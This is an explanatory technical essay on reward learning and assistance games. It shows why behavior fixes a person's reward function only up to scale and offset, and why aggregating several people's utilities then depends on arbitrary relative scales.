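# Why behavior does not reveal how to weigh one person's utility against another's in reward learning

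## Why does the scale of one person's reward function not matter to an assistant?

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what a person wants from evidence about them, usually their choices. The system represents what it infers as a reward function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person likes better. An assistant is an AI system that learns this function and then acts to maximize the person's total reward.

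Someone whose reward is 3 for tea and 1 for coffee makes the same choices as someone whose reward is 300 for tea and 100 for coffee, so we can't tell from those choices which numbers are right. More generally, any reward function R leads to the same choices as aR + b, where a is a positive multiplier, the scale, and b is a constant, the offset. An assistant that serves one person can usually use any of these functions and do equally well. An assistant that adds up the rewards of several people cannot, because a person whose numbers happen to be a hundred times larger counts a hundred times as much. Economists and philosophers have long debated this problem, which they call interpersonal comparisons of utility.

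### Policies and the assistance game

The usual model of acting over time is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in a state s, someone takes an action m, and the world moves to a next state s′ with a probability that depends on s and m. The step yields a reward R(s, m, s′). A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the total reward it brings on average:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

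Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over random outcomes, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

An assistant should not simply adopt the reward function it infers. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that watches people get coffee in the morning. The robot can learn that they want coffee, but it would not help them by wanting coffee for itself. The paper instead proposes a game between a person and an assistant in which both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function. Researchers call this an assistance game or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

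The game starts with a random draw of a starting state and a hidden parameter θ, which selects one reward function from a set. Both players know the prior, which gives the probabilities of the draw, but only the person sees θ. At every step, both observe the state, act, receive the same reward and see what the other did. Because they share a reward, the person gains by teaching and the assistant by learning, although the rules don't explicitly include either. Later work has kept this basic structure. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the person moves first at each step, and the prior is again common knowledge. *AssistanceZero* (2025) handles about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible reward parameters, while a few earlier studies handled around ten or fewer.

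A two-player game in which only the person learns the reward parameter θ can be reduced to a planning problem for one. The planner is an imagined coordinator who plans for both players before the person learns θ, and who treats θ as a hidden part of the state. Because the person's right action depends on θ, the coordinator gives the person a decision rule (if θ is this, do that) and gives the assistant an action. It then observes what the person does and updates its probabilities for θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that such a planner can match any pair of policies in the original game, and that an optimal assistant needs to track only the current state and its belief about θ. The drawback is the number of decision rules. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) counts one for every way of assigning actions to parameters, so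 a person with 3 actions and 10 possible parameters has 3¹⁰, or 59,049.

In the 2016 paper's example, a person needs office supplies. She first makes two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. The assistant then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, and the assistant initially treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Suppose she makes two staples whenever θ is below ⅓. An assistant that sees two staples then infers that θ is between 0 and ⅓, with an average of ⅙. On average, 90 staples would be worth 75 to her, 50 of each would be worth 50, and 90 paperclips would be worth 15.

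Under the best pair of policies, she chooses a mixed pair at θ = 0.49, even though it is worth only 1 to her and two staples are worth 1.02. Two staples would lead the assistant to make 90 more, worth 45.9, while a mixed pair leads it to make 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. She makes the same choice for every θ between 41/92 and 51/92.

### The proof, and the trouble with the offset

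Multiply every number in the office by ten and nobody has a reason to act differently. To see that this holds in general, replace R by R′ = aR + b with a greater than 0, and take any policy π. Its value becomes

J′(π) = E[(ar₀ + b) + γ(ar₁ + b) + γ²(ar₂ + b) + …] = aJ(π) + b/(1 − γ)

because 1 + γ + γ² + … adds up to 1/(1 − γ). The last term is the same for every policy, so it drops out when one subtracts the value of a second policy ρ:

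J′(π) − J′(ρ) = a[J(π) − J(ρ)]

Since a is positive, the two differences have the same sign, so R′ ranks all policies exactly as R does. Replacing R with R′ is therefore as harmless for an assistant that has to settle for second best as for one that finds the optimum. The argument holds however the policy picks its actions and however the world responds to them. It covers randomized policies, policies that depend on the whole past, and the pairs of policies in an assistance game, provided that the same multiplier applies to every θ. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the scale to a choice between dollars and cents, and the offset to background reward received whatever the agent does.

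The background reward b can change which policy is best when the policy controls how long the task lasts. In the proof, every policy collects b at every step forever. In a task that ends after T steps, without discounting, the constant adds b times T, and T may depend on the policy. *RL Solutions Chap3*, a set of worked exercises, gives the case of an agent in a maze. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, the direct way out takes 10 steps and a ramble takes 50. The totals are −10 and −50, so the direct way is better. Adding 2 to the reward for every step changes the totals to 10 and 50, so the agent does better to stay in the maze. Discounting shrinks the effect without removing it, since b then contributes b(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), which still grows with T when b is positive.

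In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) adopt the convention that a finished task stays forever in a terminal state with reward 0. Zero then means "as good as being finished", so an assistant that shifts the earlier rewards but leaves the terminal state at 0 changes what the person is supposed to want. The zero point also matters when success is measured as a share of the best possible result, as *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) does with its approximation factor α. If everyone receives a bonus of 1,000, ninety percent of the best total becomes a different target. Tripling every reward causes neither problem, because the terminal state's reward stays at 0, the rambling route is still worse than the direct way out, and the ninety percent target triples along with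 the best total.

### What optimal behavior leaves open

So far R was given, but an assistant has to infer it from observed behavior, which typically leaves much more undetermined than a scale and an offset. Inferring a reward function from behavior over time is called inverse reinforcement learning. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, traces back to 1998 the observation that even perfect information about optimal behavior does not determine the reward function.

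Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. In the form that Amin and Singh use, reward depends only on the state. Write P_π for the table of probabilities with which the person's policy moves the world from each state to each other state, P_m for the same table when the person takes action m, and V for the list of values of the states under the policy, which works out as V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, with I the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when

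(P_π − P_m)V ≥ 0 for every action m.

These inequalities mean that there is no state in which the person would gain by doing m once and then going back to the policy. R enters them only through V, and V is proportional to R, so if R satisfies them, aR does too. The reward function that is zero everywhere also satisfies them for any policy, since it makes all actions equally good. The reward functions that satisfy the inequalities form a cone with its tip at zero. Observing more states or actions can narrow the cone, but it cannot show how far along a ray the true reward function lies.

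Skalse and colleagues let the reward depend on the whole transition, R(s, m, s′), and classify the kinds of ambiguity that result. One kind is potential shaping, which assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. This is like paying a hiker for every meter climbed and charging the same for every meter descended. Along any path the additions cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. No policy can change its starting state, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Ng and colleagues (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that shaping and positive linear transformation preserve optimal policies, and that any other change can lead to worse ones unless one assumes more about the environment. The offset is a special case of shaping, because setting Φ to −b/(1 − γ) in every state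 adds exactly b per step. Skalse and colleagues require Φ to be 0 in terminal states, which rules out this special case when tasks end, consistent with the maze example.

Redistribution is an ambiguity in how reward depends on chance. Suppose a taxi arrives on time with probability 1/2, and the person's reward is 4 if it does and 0 if it is late. A reward of 2 either way has the same average, so both versions predict that she will walk if walking is worth 3. In general, moving reward among the possible next states does not change the predicted behavior as long as the expected reward for each action in each state stays the same.

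Optimality-preserving transformations form an even larger class. Each one takes any function Ψ on states as the new values and sets the new rewards so that, for every action, the expected reward plus γ times the expected Ψ of the next state equals Ψ(s) if the action was optimal under the old rewards and is less than Ψ(s) if it was not. The shortfall can be any size. If a person always takes tea when coffee and water are also available, her choices show that tea is best for her, but not how much worse coffee is or whether she prefers coffee to water. Skalse and colleagues proved that knowing every optimal policy in one environment narrows R down to this class and no further. The class includes scaling, potential shaping and redistribution.

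If an assistant will only ever work in the environment where it learned, any reward function in the class is harmless, because they all recommend the same best policies. In another environment, they can recommend different ones. If the taxis improve and come on time nine times in ten, the person with rewards 4 and 0 expects 3.6 and takes one, while the person who gets 2 either way still walks. Skalse and colleagues show more generally that when the transition probabilities change, redistribution alone can leave the learned reward for the affected actions essentially unconstrained. A wrong scale, however, remains harmless in every new environment, because the invariance proof used no fact about the environment.

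New environments cause the trouble, but observing a person in them can also reduce it. Amin and Singh study an observer who can choose the environment, like a psychologist who rearranges a mouse's maze. They call an ambiguity experimental if some other environment would resolve it and representational if none would. When the observer can impose any transition probabilities on a fixed set of states and actions, a small number of environments, growing only logarithmically, is enough to remove all the experimental ambiguity. The remaining ambiguity is exactly the family aR + b. Two reward functions lead to the same optimal behavior in every environment if and only if they become identical once each is shifted and rescaled to run from 0 to 1, as (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1). The one exception is a person who is indifferent to everything, whose arbitrary behavior may match any preference.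 The result requires rewards to depend only on states. If they could depend on transitions, no change of environment would remove the ambiguity from potential shaping either.

### Choices between lotteries

People also reveal what they want by the risks they accept. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and orthodox decision theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* summarizes it, holds that one should prefer the option with the greatest expected value by one's own lights. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave this a foundation in the 1940s. Their theorem starts from four conditions on a person's preferences:

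- She can compare any two lotteries.
- Her comparisons never run in a circle.
- If she prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- If she prefers A to B, she still does after someone mixes both with the same third lottery in the same proportion.

Anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if she were maximizing the expected value of some utility function u on outcomes. Here, u measures the value of a whole outcome. For behavior over time, that value is the total reward over the whole course of events.

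The proof includes a method for measuring utility. The best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0. For any outcome x, the utility u(x) is the probability p at which the person is indifferent between getting x for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. If the lowest chance of the best outcome she would accept in exchange for x is 70 percent, then u(x) = 0.7. Unlike a ranking, these utilities show whether coffee is closer in value to tea or to water, which optimal choices in a single environment do not reveal.

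It does not reach the scale. Suppose another function v also describes her choices. Then v has to respect the same indifference, so

v(x) = u(x)·v(best) + (1 − u(x))·v(worst) = [v(best) − v(worst)]·u(x) + v(worst)

which is au + b, with a the distance between best and worst as v measures it. Nothing she does constrains that distance. Two people, one of whom lives through everything with great intensity and the other calmly, can give the same p for every outcome on the list.

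Skalse and colleagues extend the theorem to rewards that arrive step by step. Choices between lotteries over whole courses of events determine R up to three things: the reward of transitions that can never occur, potential shaping that gives every starting state the same Φ, and a positive multiplier. They also consider a person who ranks fragments of behavior without error, including a single step against nothing. This ranking shows which steps are better than nothing, which fixes the zero and removes the offset, but it still leaves the multiplier undetermined.

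If the evidence depends on R only through which policy, path or lottery ranks highest, then R and aR produce identical evidence for any positive a. Combining sources of evidence does not help either. Skalse and colleagues show that two sources with different ambiguities leave less ambiguity together than either leaves alone, but any ambiguity that all the sources share remains. The usual models can infer a scale from people's mistakes if the frequency of a mistake depends on how much reward is at stake, but only by assuming a value for the person's tendency to err. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) also warn that simple models of choice never quite fit real people, which can make the inferred reward function wrong in ways that more data will not correct if the model stays the same.

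### One person, two candidates

Amin and Singh conclude that distinguishing among members of the family aR + b is irrelevant. They are right for an assistant that has narrowed the person's wishes down to a single family. But the distinction can matter if the assistant is still unsure between two families, even when only one person is involved.

Suppose an assistant that manages someone's calendar can either book the gym for an hour or leave the hour free. The evidence so far leaves two equally probable candidates for the person's reward function. The gym is better by 1 under the fitness candidate, and the free hour is better by 2 under the rest candidate. The assistant averages over the candidates, which gives ½ × 1 in favor of the gym and ½ × 2 in favor of the free hour, so it leaves the hour free. Tripling the fitness candidate doesn't change how the person it describes would behave in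 any environment or choose between any lotteries. But the average is now ½ × 3 for the gym against ½ × 2 for the free hour, so the assistant books the gym.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that averaging the candidate reward functions is optimal for an assistant that has finished learning and must now act, because a policy's expected total reward over the candidates equals its total reward under their average. The office assistant did this when it acted on θ = ⅙. The invariance proof does not cover this case, because it allowed only a single multiplier for all values of θ, and tripling the fitness candidate leaves the other unchanged.

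Stuart Armstrong sets out the algebra in *Intertheoretic Utility Comparison: Simple Theory*, part of joint work with Toby Ord, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Will MacAskill. He considers an agent unsure of its own utility function, so there is no question of bargaining or extortion between rivals. If u has probability p and v has probability 1 − p, it is natural to maximize w = pu + (1 − p)v. Adding a constant c to u adds pc to w, which changes no decision. Multiplying u by r generally produces a function that is not a rescaling of w, so it can change decisions. In a companion post, *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, he gives an extreme case from ethics. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of one in a trillion to a theory on which the value of a population is its average utility times two to the power of its size. An option that creates ten thousand people then carries a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, a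 number of 3,011 digits, so the theory determines the choice despite its tiny probability.

A larger multiplier on a candidate affects the assistant's decision in the same way as a higher probability. In the calendar example, the assistant books the gym when p × a × 1 exceeds (1 − p) × 2, where p is the probability of the fitness candidate and a is its multiplier. This requires p to be above ⅔ when a = 1, but only above ⅖ when a = 3. Evidence can correct p but not a. If the person keeps skipping the gym, p falls, and once one candidate is practically certain, its multiplier no longer matters. As long as doubt remains, the decision depends partly on an arbitrary number.

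Working systems can still act despite this, because part of their design already sets the multipliers. In the office example, that part is the rule that the values of a paperclip and a staple add up to 1. Suppose the evidence leaves even odds that the person cares only about staples (θ = 0) or values a paperclip at four staples (θ = 0.8). Under the rule, a paperclip is worth 0.4 on average and a staple 0.6, so the assistant makes 90 staples, which have an expected value of 54, compared with 50 for making 50 of each and 36 for 90 paperclips. The designer could instead have fixed the value of a staple at 1. The two possibilities would represent the same preferences as before, but a paperclip would now be worth either 0 or 4, or 2 on average. The assistant would then make 90 paperclips, with an expected value of 180, compared with 150 for making 50 of each and 90 for 90 staples.

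Larger models do this less visibly. In their navigation experiments, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a place by 3 or 10 features and draw each feature's weight uniformly from −1 to 1. *Goal completion* describes another common arrangement, which caps the sum of the weights' absolute values at 1 to keep the reward between −1 and 1. With the largest weights allowed, a person who cares about only one of ten features has a weight of 1 in both arrangements. A person who cares about all ten equally has ten weights of 1 under the navigation prior and ten weights of 0.1 under the cap, so she counts ten times as much under the navigation prior when the assistant averages the two people's rewards.

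## Why does the scale matter when an assistant serves several people?

An assistant that serves several people has to decide how much each person's wishes count. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance game to this case. N people and one assistant share a world, and each person i has a reward function Rᵢ that the assistant cannot see. The designer picks a welfare function W, which combines the N reward functions into one objective for the assistant. The paper's two examples are the utilitarian objective, R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N, and the egalitarian objective, which is the smallest of the N rewards. The people act first, which shows what they want, and the assistant then acts on what it has learned. Each person maximizes her own Rᵢ while the assistant maximizes W, so they no longer share a reward, and a person may gain by acting as if she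 wanted something else.

In that paper, W combines the rewards at each step. A follow-up by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), also titled *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, instead combines each person's total reward over all steps. This makes no difference when W is the sum, but it does when W is the minimum. If one person gets 1 today and the other gets 1 tomorrow, the smaller reward is 0 on both days, but the smaller total is 1. From here on, W combines totals.

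### Where the first papers get the scale

A sum of people's rewards depends on the scale used for each person, and both papers fix these scales by assumption. In the first, people choose repeatedly among several options. Each option has a fixed reward between 0 and 1 for each person, and the assistant sees what people choose but not the rewards they receive. Fickinger and colleagues assume that each person's rewards across the options add up to 1. The follow-up uses whole-number rewards below a common bound for one result, and utilities that add up to 1 in an example with three voters and three alternatives.

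Putting the same bound on everyone's rewards does not fix the scale, because rewards that run from 0 to 1 and rewards that run from 0 to 100 can both satisfy it. Requiring each person's rewards to add up to 1 is not quite enough either. Suppose a person's rewards for three options are (1, 0, 0). Multiplying each by 0.1 and adding 0.3 gives (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), which also adds up to 1 and leads to the same choices if she never errs, but the gap between her best and worst options shrinks from 1 to 0.1. The requirement fixes the scale only together with a zero point, such as a rule that everyone's worst option scores 0.

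An assistant can do badly even when it knows the scale of each person's utility. Suppose nobody ever errs, and the assistant watches people choose before settling on one option. Fickinger and colleagues proved that it loses nothing with one person, but that with several people, for some reward functions, its loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The follow-up gives an example with two people whose utilities for three options are (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6). The middle option has the highest sum, 0.8 against 0.6 for either of the others, but neither person ever chooses it. An assistant that settles on an option it has seen someone choose therefore loses 0.2 in every round. Offering the two people lotteries would help, because their answers would show that each of them places the middle option two thirds of the way from their worst option to their best.

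Designers still set scales by convention. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) represents each stakeholder's preferences as a list of weights, rescales each list so that the squares of its weights add up to 1, and averages the lists. The paper notes that averaging requires a common normalization, and that one could instead make the weights themselves add up to 1.

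The choice of scale can change which candidate wins. Suppose one stakeholder cares only about the first of two features and another cares about both equally. Under the squares convention, their weights are (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), which average to about (0.85, 0.35). If each stakeholder's weights must instead add up to 1, the second stakeholder's become (0.5, 0.5) and the average is (0.75, 0.25). If candidate X leads by 3 points on the first feature and candidate Y leads by 8 on the second, Y wins by about 2.8 to 2.6 under the squares convention, but X wins by 2.25 to 2 under the other.

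### Ann and Bob

Suppose Ann and Bob share an assistant that has to choose one of five plans for a day they will spend together. Their utilities are:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Bob | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Sum | 15 | 16 | 6 | 6 | 10 |

Plan B has the highest sum. If we multiply Ann's utilities by a positive number c, plan A's sum becomes 10c + 5 and plan B's becomes 6c + 10, so A has the higher sum when c is above 1.25 and B does when c is below 1.25. The other three plans never have the highest sum, because B's is higher than theirs at every c.

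The assistant can't learn whether to choose A or B by asking Ann and Bob about lotteries, however many questions it asks. Ann is indifferent between B and a lottery that gives A with probability 60 percent and E with probability 40 percent, because 0.6 × 10c + 0.4 × 0 = 6c. This holds whether c is 0.01 or 100. Bob is indifferent between A and a lottery that gives B or C with equal probability, because half of 10 is 5, and he would still be indifferent if all his utilities were multiplied by the same positive number. Their answers therefore determine each row of the table only up to its own scale and offset.

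*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) makes the same point about reward functions in general and concludes that methods whose results do not depend on anyone's scale are strongly preferable to the sum.

### Why more data does not help

No amount of such evidence can settle the matter. To show this, we can write each person's reward function as aᵢSᵢ plus an offset, where Sᵢ is the function's shape, standardized by any fixed rule, and aᵢ is its scale. Let S be the list of everyone's shapes, a the list of scales, and D everything the assistant has observed.

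The assumption is that each person's way of acting depends only on her own reward function and on what she has seen so far, and that it stays the same when someone multiplies her reward function by a positive number. The probability of D is then a product of three kinds of factor: the probability of each person's action given the history and her shape, the probability of each action by the assistant given the history, and the probability of each change in the world. No factor contains a. Therefore P(D | S, a) = P(D | S), and Bayes' rule gives

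P(a | S, D) = P(D | S, a) P(a | S) / P(D | S) = P(a | S).

Given the shapes, the data D don't change the assistant's beliefs about the scales. This is true for every possible D, so more observations wouldn't change those beliefs either. The argument still holds if the list a also includes the offsets, as long as they don't affect behavior either.

Data can still shift the assistant's overall beliefs about the scales if its prior links scale to shape. Suppose the designer assumed that people who love music feel everything more strongly. When the assistant learns that Ann loves music, it raises its estimate of her scale. But the designer supplied this link, and nothing Ann or Bob does could show it to be wrong.

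The assistant can act on its prior over c. If it gives even odds to c = 1 and c = 2, the average is 1.5, and it chooses A by 20 to 19. If it instead gives them probabilities of 80 and 20 percent, the average is 1.2, and it chooses B by 17.2 to 17. The choice still depends on the prior after any number of lottery questions.

Even a prior about the ratio between the two scales may not be enough. Suppose the assistant thinks it equally likely that one unit of Ann's utility counts as much as three units of Bob's or a third of a unit. If it keeps Bob's numbers fixed, Ann's multiplier is 3 or ⅓, which averages 5/3, and A wins by about 21.7 to 20. If it keeps Ann's numbers fixed, Bob's multiplier is ⅓ or 3, which also averages 5/3, and B wins by about 22.7 to 18.3. Both calculations use the same belief about the ratio, so to get a definite answer the assistant needs beliefs about both scales in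 some shared unit.

### People who respond to the assistant

The assumption clearly holds for a person who ignores the assistant and chooses whatever is best for her. But in an assistance game, people also choose their actions to influence what the assistant infers. One might hope that a person with a larger utility scale would try harder to do this.

At a larger scale, Ann would have more to gain from misleading the assistant, but also more to lose. In the follow-up paper by Fickinger and colleagues, each person maximizes a weighted total of the reward from her own demonstration and the expected reward from what the assistant does afterwards. Multiplying her reward function by a positive number c multiplies both. If Ann loses 2 now and gains 3 later by giving a misleading demonstration, she loses 2c and gains 3c at any other scale, so she gives it in every case. More generally, for any fixed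 plan for the assistant and fixed strategies for the other people, Ann's expected total becomes c times what it was, plus a constant, so the same strategies are best for her. This is true of everyone, so if no one can do better by changing only her own strategy, that remains true when the scales change.

Asking people directly for their scale doesn't help. If the assistant gives more weight to people who report a large c, Ann does better by reporting a large c, whatever her true c is. If it ignores the reports, she has no reason to favor one answer over another. She might then tell the truth, but only to break a tie, and the proof assumes that people break ties the same way at every scale.

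The proof does not cover people who make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, because their behavior changes with the scale. It also does not cover people who know how strongly someone else feels and act on it, because Ann's behavior would then depend on Bob's scale.

### Which ambiguities survive addition

The scale is one of several things that behavior leaves open, and most of the others cause less trouble in a sum. Take potential shaping, which leaves one person's ranking of policies unchanged. If the assistant has Ann's reward function wrong by a shaping term with Φ₁ and Bob's by one with Φ₂, their sum is

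R₁ + R₂ + γ[Φ₁(s′) + Φ₂(s′)] − [Φ₁(s) + Φ₂(s)].

This is the true sum plus a single shaping term with Φ = Φ₁ + Φ₂, so it ranks all policies as the true sum does. A shaping error about Ann, however large, doesn't make Bob worse off. Constant offsets add up to another constant, which is harmless if the policy can't affect how long the task lasts. Redistributing reward among the possible next states is also harmless as long as the environment stays the same, because the expected rewards add.

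Separate rescaling is different. In general, a₁R₁ + a₂R₂ is a multiple of R₁ + R₂ only if a₁ equals a₂.

Optimality-preserving transformations, which can change how far a person's other options fall short of her best, can also change which option has the highest total utility. The person with utilities (0.6, 0.4, 0) would choose the same option if her utilities were (1, 0, 0). Added to (0, 0.4, 0.6), her actual utilities make the middle option best, while the alternative makes the first option best by 1 to 0.6. Choices between lotteries can remove this ambiguity but not the ambiguity of scale, so the two need different remedies.

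The sum of shaped rewards above has a single γ, so it assumes that Ann and Bob discount the future at the same rate. If they don't, shaping still changes each person's total only by a constant, and adding the totals still ranks policies correctly. But the assistant can no longer merge the two reward functions into one and plan with the result. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) proves that when people discount differently, a combined reward function can meet a small set of natural conditions only if it depends on the past as well as the current state and action.

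### The Pareto frontier

Ann's and Bob's behavior does rule out some plans. Plan B is at least as good as C, D and E for both of them and better for one, however we rescale their utilities. A and B are both Pareto optimal, since Ann prefers A and Bob prefers B. So are the lotteries between A and B, which all tie for the highest sum when c is exactly 1.25. Together they form the Pareto frontier, the set of Pareto optimal possibilities, which the assistant can find without knowing c.

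The same holds for policies over time. Alamdari and colleagues describe a policy by how often it leads to each combination of state and action. A person's expected total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by her reward for that combination. The possible frequencies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and so do the possible lists of everyone's totals, J₁ to J_N.

Suppose the assistant chooses the policy that maximizes w₁J₁ + … + w_NJ_N, with every weight w positive. That policy is Pareto optimal, because any policy that was better for someone and worse for nobody would have a higher weighted sum. Every Pareto optimal policy also maximizes such a sum for some choice of positive weights, because the set of possible totals is convex and has flat faces.

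Let J₁ to J_N be the totals that the assistant calculates from the shapes it has learned. The sum of people's actual utilities is then a₁J₁ + … + a_NJ_N plus a constant, so the unknown scales a₁ to a_N are the weights. Each point on the frontier is the right choice for a utilitarian assistant under some assignment of scales, and behavior fits all the assignments equally well.

With five plans the answer jumps from B to A at a single value of c. When people can share something, it moves gradually. Suppose the assistant has an hour to divide. If Ann gets a fraction x of it, her utility is c√x and Bob's is √(1 − x), so each gains less from every additional minute. The sum is highest at

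x = c² / (1 + c²).

Ann should get half of the hour if c is 1, four fifths if c is 2, nine tenths if c is 3, and one fifth if c is ½. Her choices between lotteries are the same in all four cases. For example, she is indifferent between getting a quarter of the hour for certain and an even chance of getting all of it or none.

### What other welfare functions need

Whether a different welfare function W would avoid the problem depends on what information about people's utilities it requires, which economists have worked out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes a framework that Amartya Sen introduced in 1970. It first specifies which changes to people's utilities leave the information in them the same, then requires W to give the same ranking before and after any such change. If each person's utilities are meaningful only up to her own scale and offset,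 the ranking must stay the same when we double Ann's utilities and leave Bob's alone.

d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, used this framework to compare the sum with its rivals. They considered rules that work for every possible set of utility functions over at least three options, and imposed two conditions. The ranking of two options may depend only on people's utilities for those two, and an option that is better for someone and worse for nobody must rank higher. If everyone's scale and offset can vary separately, Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem leaves only dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always decide. If the scale is common and only the offsets can vary separately, dictatorship is no longer the only possibility. Adding a condition that people's names must not matter then singles out the sum.

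The table shows which plan each rule chooses for Ann and Bob as we change Ann's numbers but not Bob's. Maximin picks the plan that makes the worst-off person's utility as high as possible. The product rule picks the plan with the highest product of people's utilities, each measured from a zero point with its own meaning, such as what happens if the assistant does nothing.

| Rule | Original numbers | Ann's doubled | Ann's halved | Ann's lowered by 4 | What it needs |
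|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | B | A | B | B | Relative scales |
| Maximin | B | B | A | A | Relative scales and offsets |
| Product | B | B | B | A | A zero point for each person |
| Ann decides | A | A | A | A | Nothing beyond Ann's ranking |

Larger numbers give Ann more influence under the sum, but smaller numbers give her more influence under maximin, because they make her the worst-off person. Maximin also depends on the offset. Lowering Ann's numbers by 4 leaves her with 6 under A and 2 under B, so the smaller of the two people's utilities is 5 under A and only 2 under B. To apply maximin, the assistant only needs to know who is worse off than whom, but if it starts from reward functions with an unknown scale and offset for each person, it has to fix both to find that out.

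Maximin also has a practical drawback. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that no single reward function can express it, except in degenerate cases, such as when only one person's rewards matter. An assistant that uses maximin therefore cannot combine everyone's rewards once and then plan as if it served one person.

The product is the only rule in the table that gives both people a say and ignores their scales, since doubling Ann's numbers doubles the product for every plan and leaves their ranking unchanged. But the product still depends on where each person's zero point is set. Assuming that everyone has the same unknown offset does not solve this problem. d'Aspremont and Gevers proved that if the scales can vary separately and the shared offset can also vary, the planner has no more usable information than if nothing were comparable at all.

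Prioritarian rules need more information than the sum does. They give extra weight to gains for the worse off, for example by adding up the square roots of people's utilities, and this requires both a common scale and a meaningful zero. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even with common scales and common offsets, a somewhat longer list of conditions still allows both the sum and leximin, a version of maximin that breaks ties by looking at the next-worst-off person.

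The models that assistants work with give little information about how one person's utility scale compares with another's. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) points out that payoffs in standard game theory have no common unit. A welfare function that needs one can therefore rank outcomes differently when each player's payoffs are rescaled separately, even though the game is the same.

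### Why Harsanyi's theorem leaves the weights open

People who defend adding up utilities often appeal to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) does so for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training language models on people's comparisons of their answers. The theorem concerns a set of social preferences, which for our purposes are the preferences that the assistant should act on. It assumes that each person's preferences between lotteries meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, that the social preferences meet them too, and that the social preferences are indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is. It follows that the social utility function V has the form

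V = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w_Nu_N + constant.

The proof first shows that V depends only on the list of people's expected utilities. If each person's expected utility is the same under two lotteries, everyone is indifferent between them, so V must be the same for both. When two lotteries are mixed in equal proportions, each person's expected utility for the mixture is the average of her expected utilities for the two. V is also an expected utility, so its value for the mixture is the average of its two values. The same holds for any other proportions, with weighted averages. A function of the list that preserves averages in this way must be a weighted sum plus a constant.

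The argument does not determine the weights. For Ann and Bob, u₁ + u₂ and 2u₁ + u₂ both meet all the conditions, but the first favors B and the second favors A. Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, accordingly describes the rules Harsanyi derived as "weighted utilitarian".

In a chapter on Harsanyi's theorem, d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008) discuss further conditions that narrow down the weights. If the social preferences must favor whatever is better for someone and worse for nobody, every weight is positive. The weights may still not be unique. For example, if Ann and Bob had identical utilities, weights of 1 and 1 would give the same V as weights of 1.5 and 0.5. One can exclude such cases by requiring that, for each person, there be two lotteries between which only that person has a preference.

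This makes the weights unique for a given V and given utility functions, but it doesn't determine which V the assistant should adopt. The weights also still depend on the scale of each person's utilities. If Ann's utilities for A and B are 10 and 6 and her weight is 2, we can describe the same social preferences by giving her utilities of 20 and 12 and a weight of 1. Sen objected for this reason that we can't determine the weights independently of the utility functions.

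Counting everyone equally still requires a common scale for their utilities. *The Sign Estimator* includes the condition that social preferences treat users symmetrically, and arrives at the plain sum of their utilities. But to apply this condition to Ann and Bob, the assistant must already know whether u₁ or 2u₁ is in the same units as Bob's u₂. Equal weights lead to B if it uses u₁ and to A if it uses 2u₁. The paper aims to recover the sum only up to a positive multiplier. Multiplying the whole sum changes no decision, but the sum already depends on the users' relative scales.

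Sen and Weymark also raised the separate objection that von Neumann–Morgenstern utility describes choices between lotteries and need not measure well-being, so a weighted sum of such utilities need not be a sum of well-being. *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* defends Harsanyi against this objection. Even if that defense succeeds, and equal differences in Ann's utility represent equal differences in her well-being, it remains open how a unit of her utility compares with a unit of Bob's.

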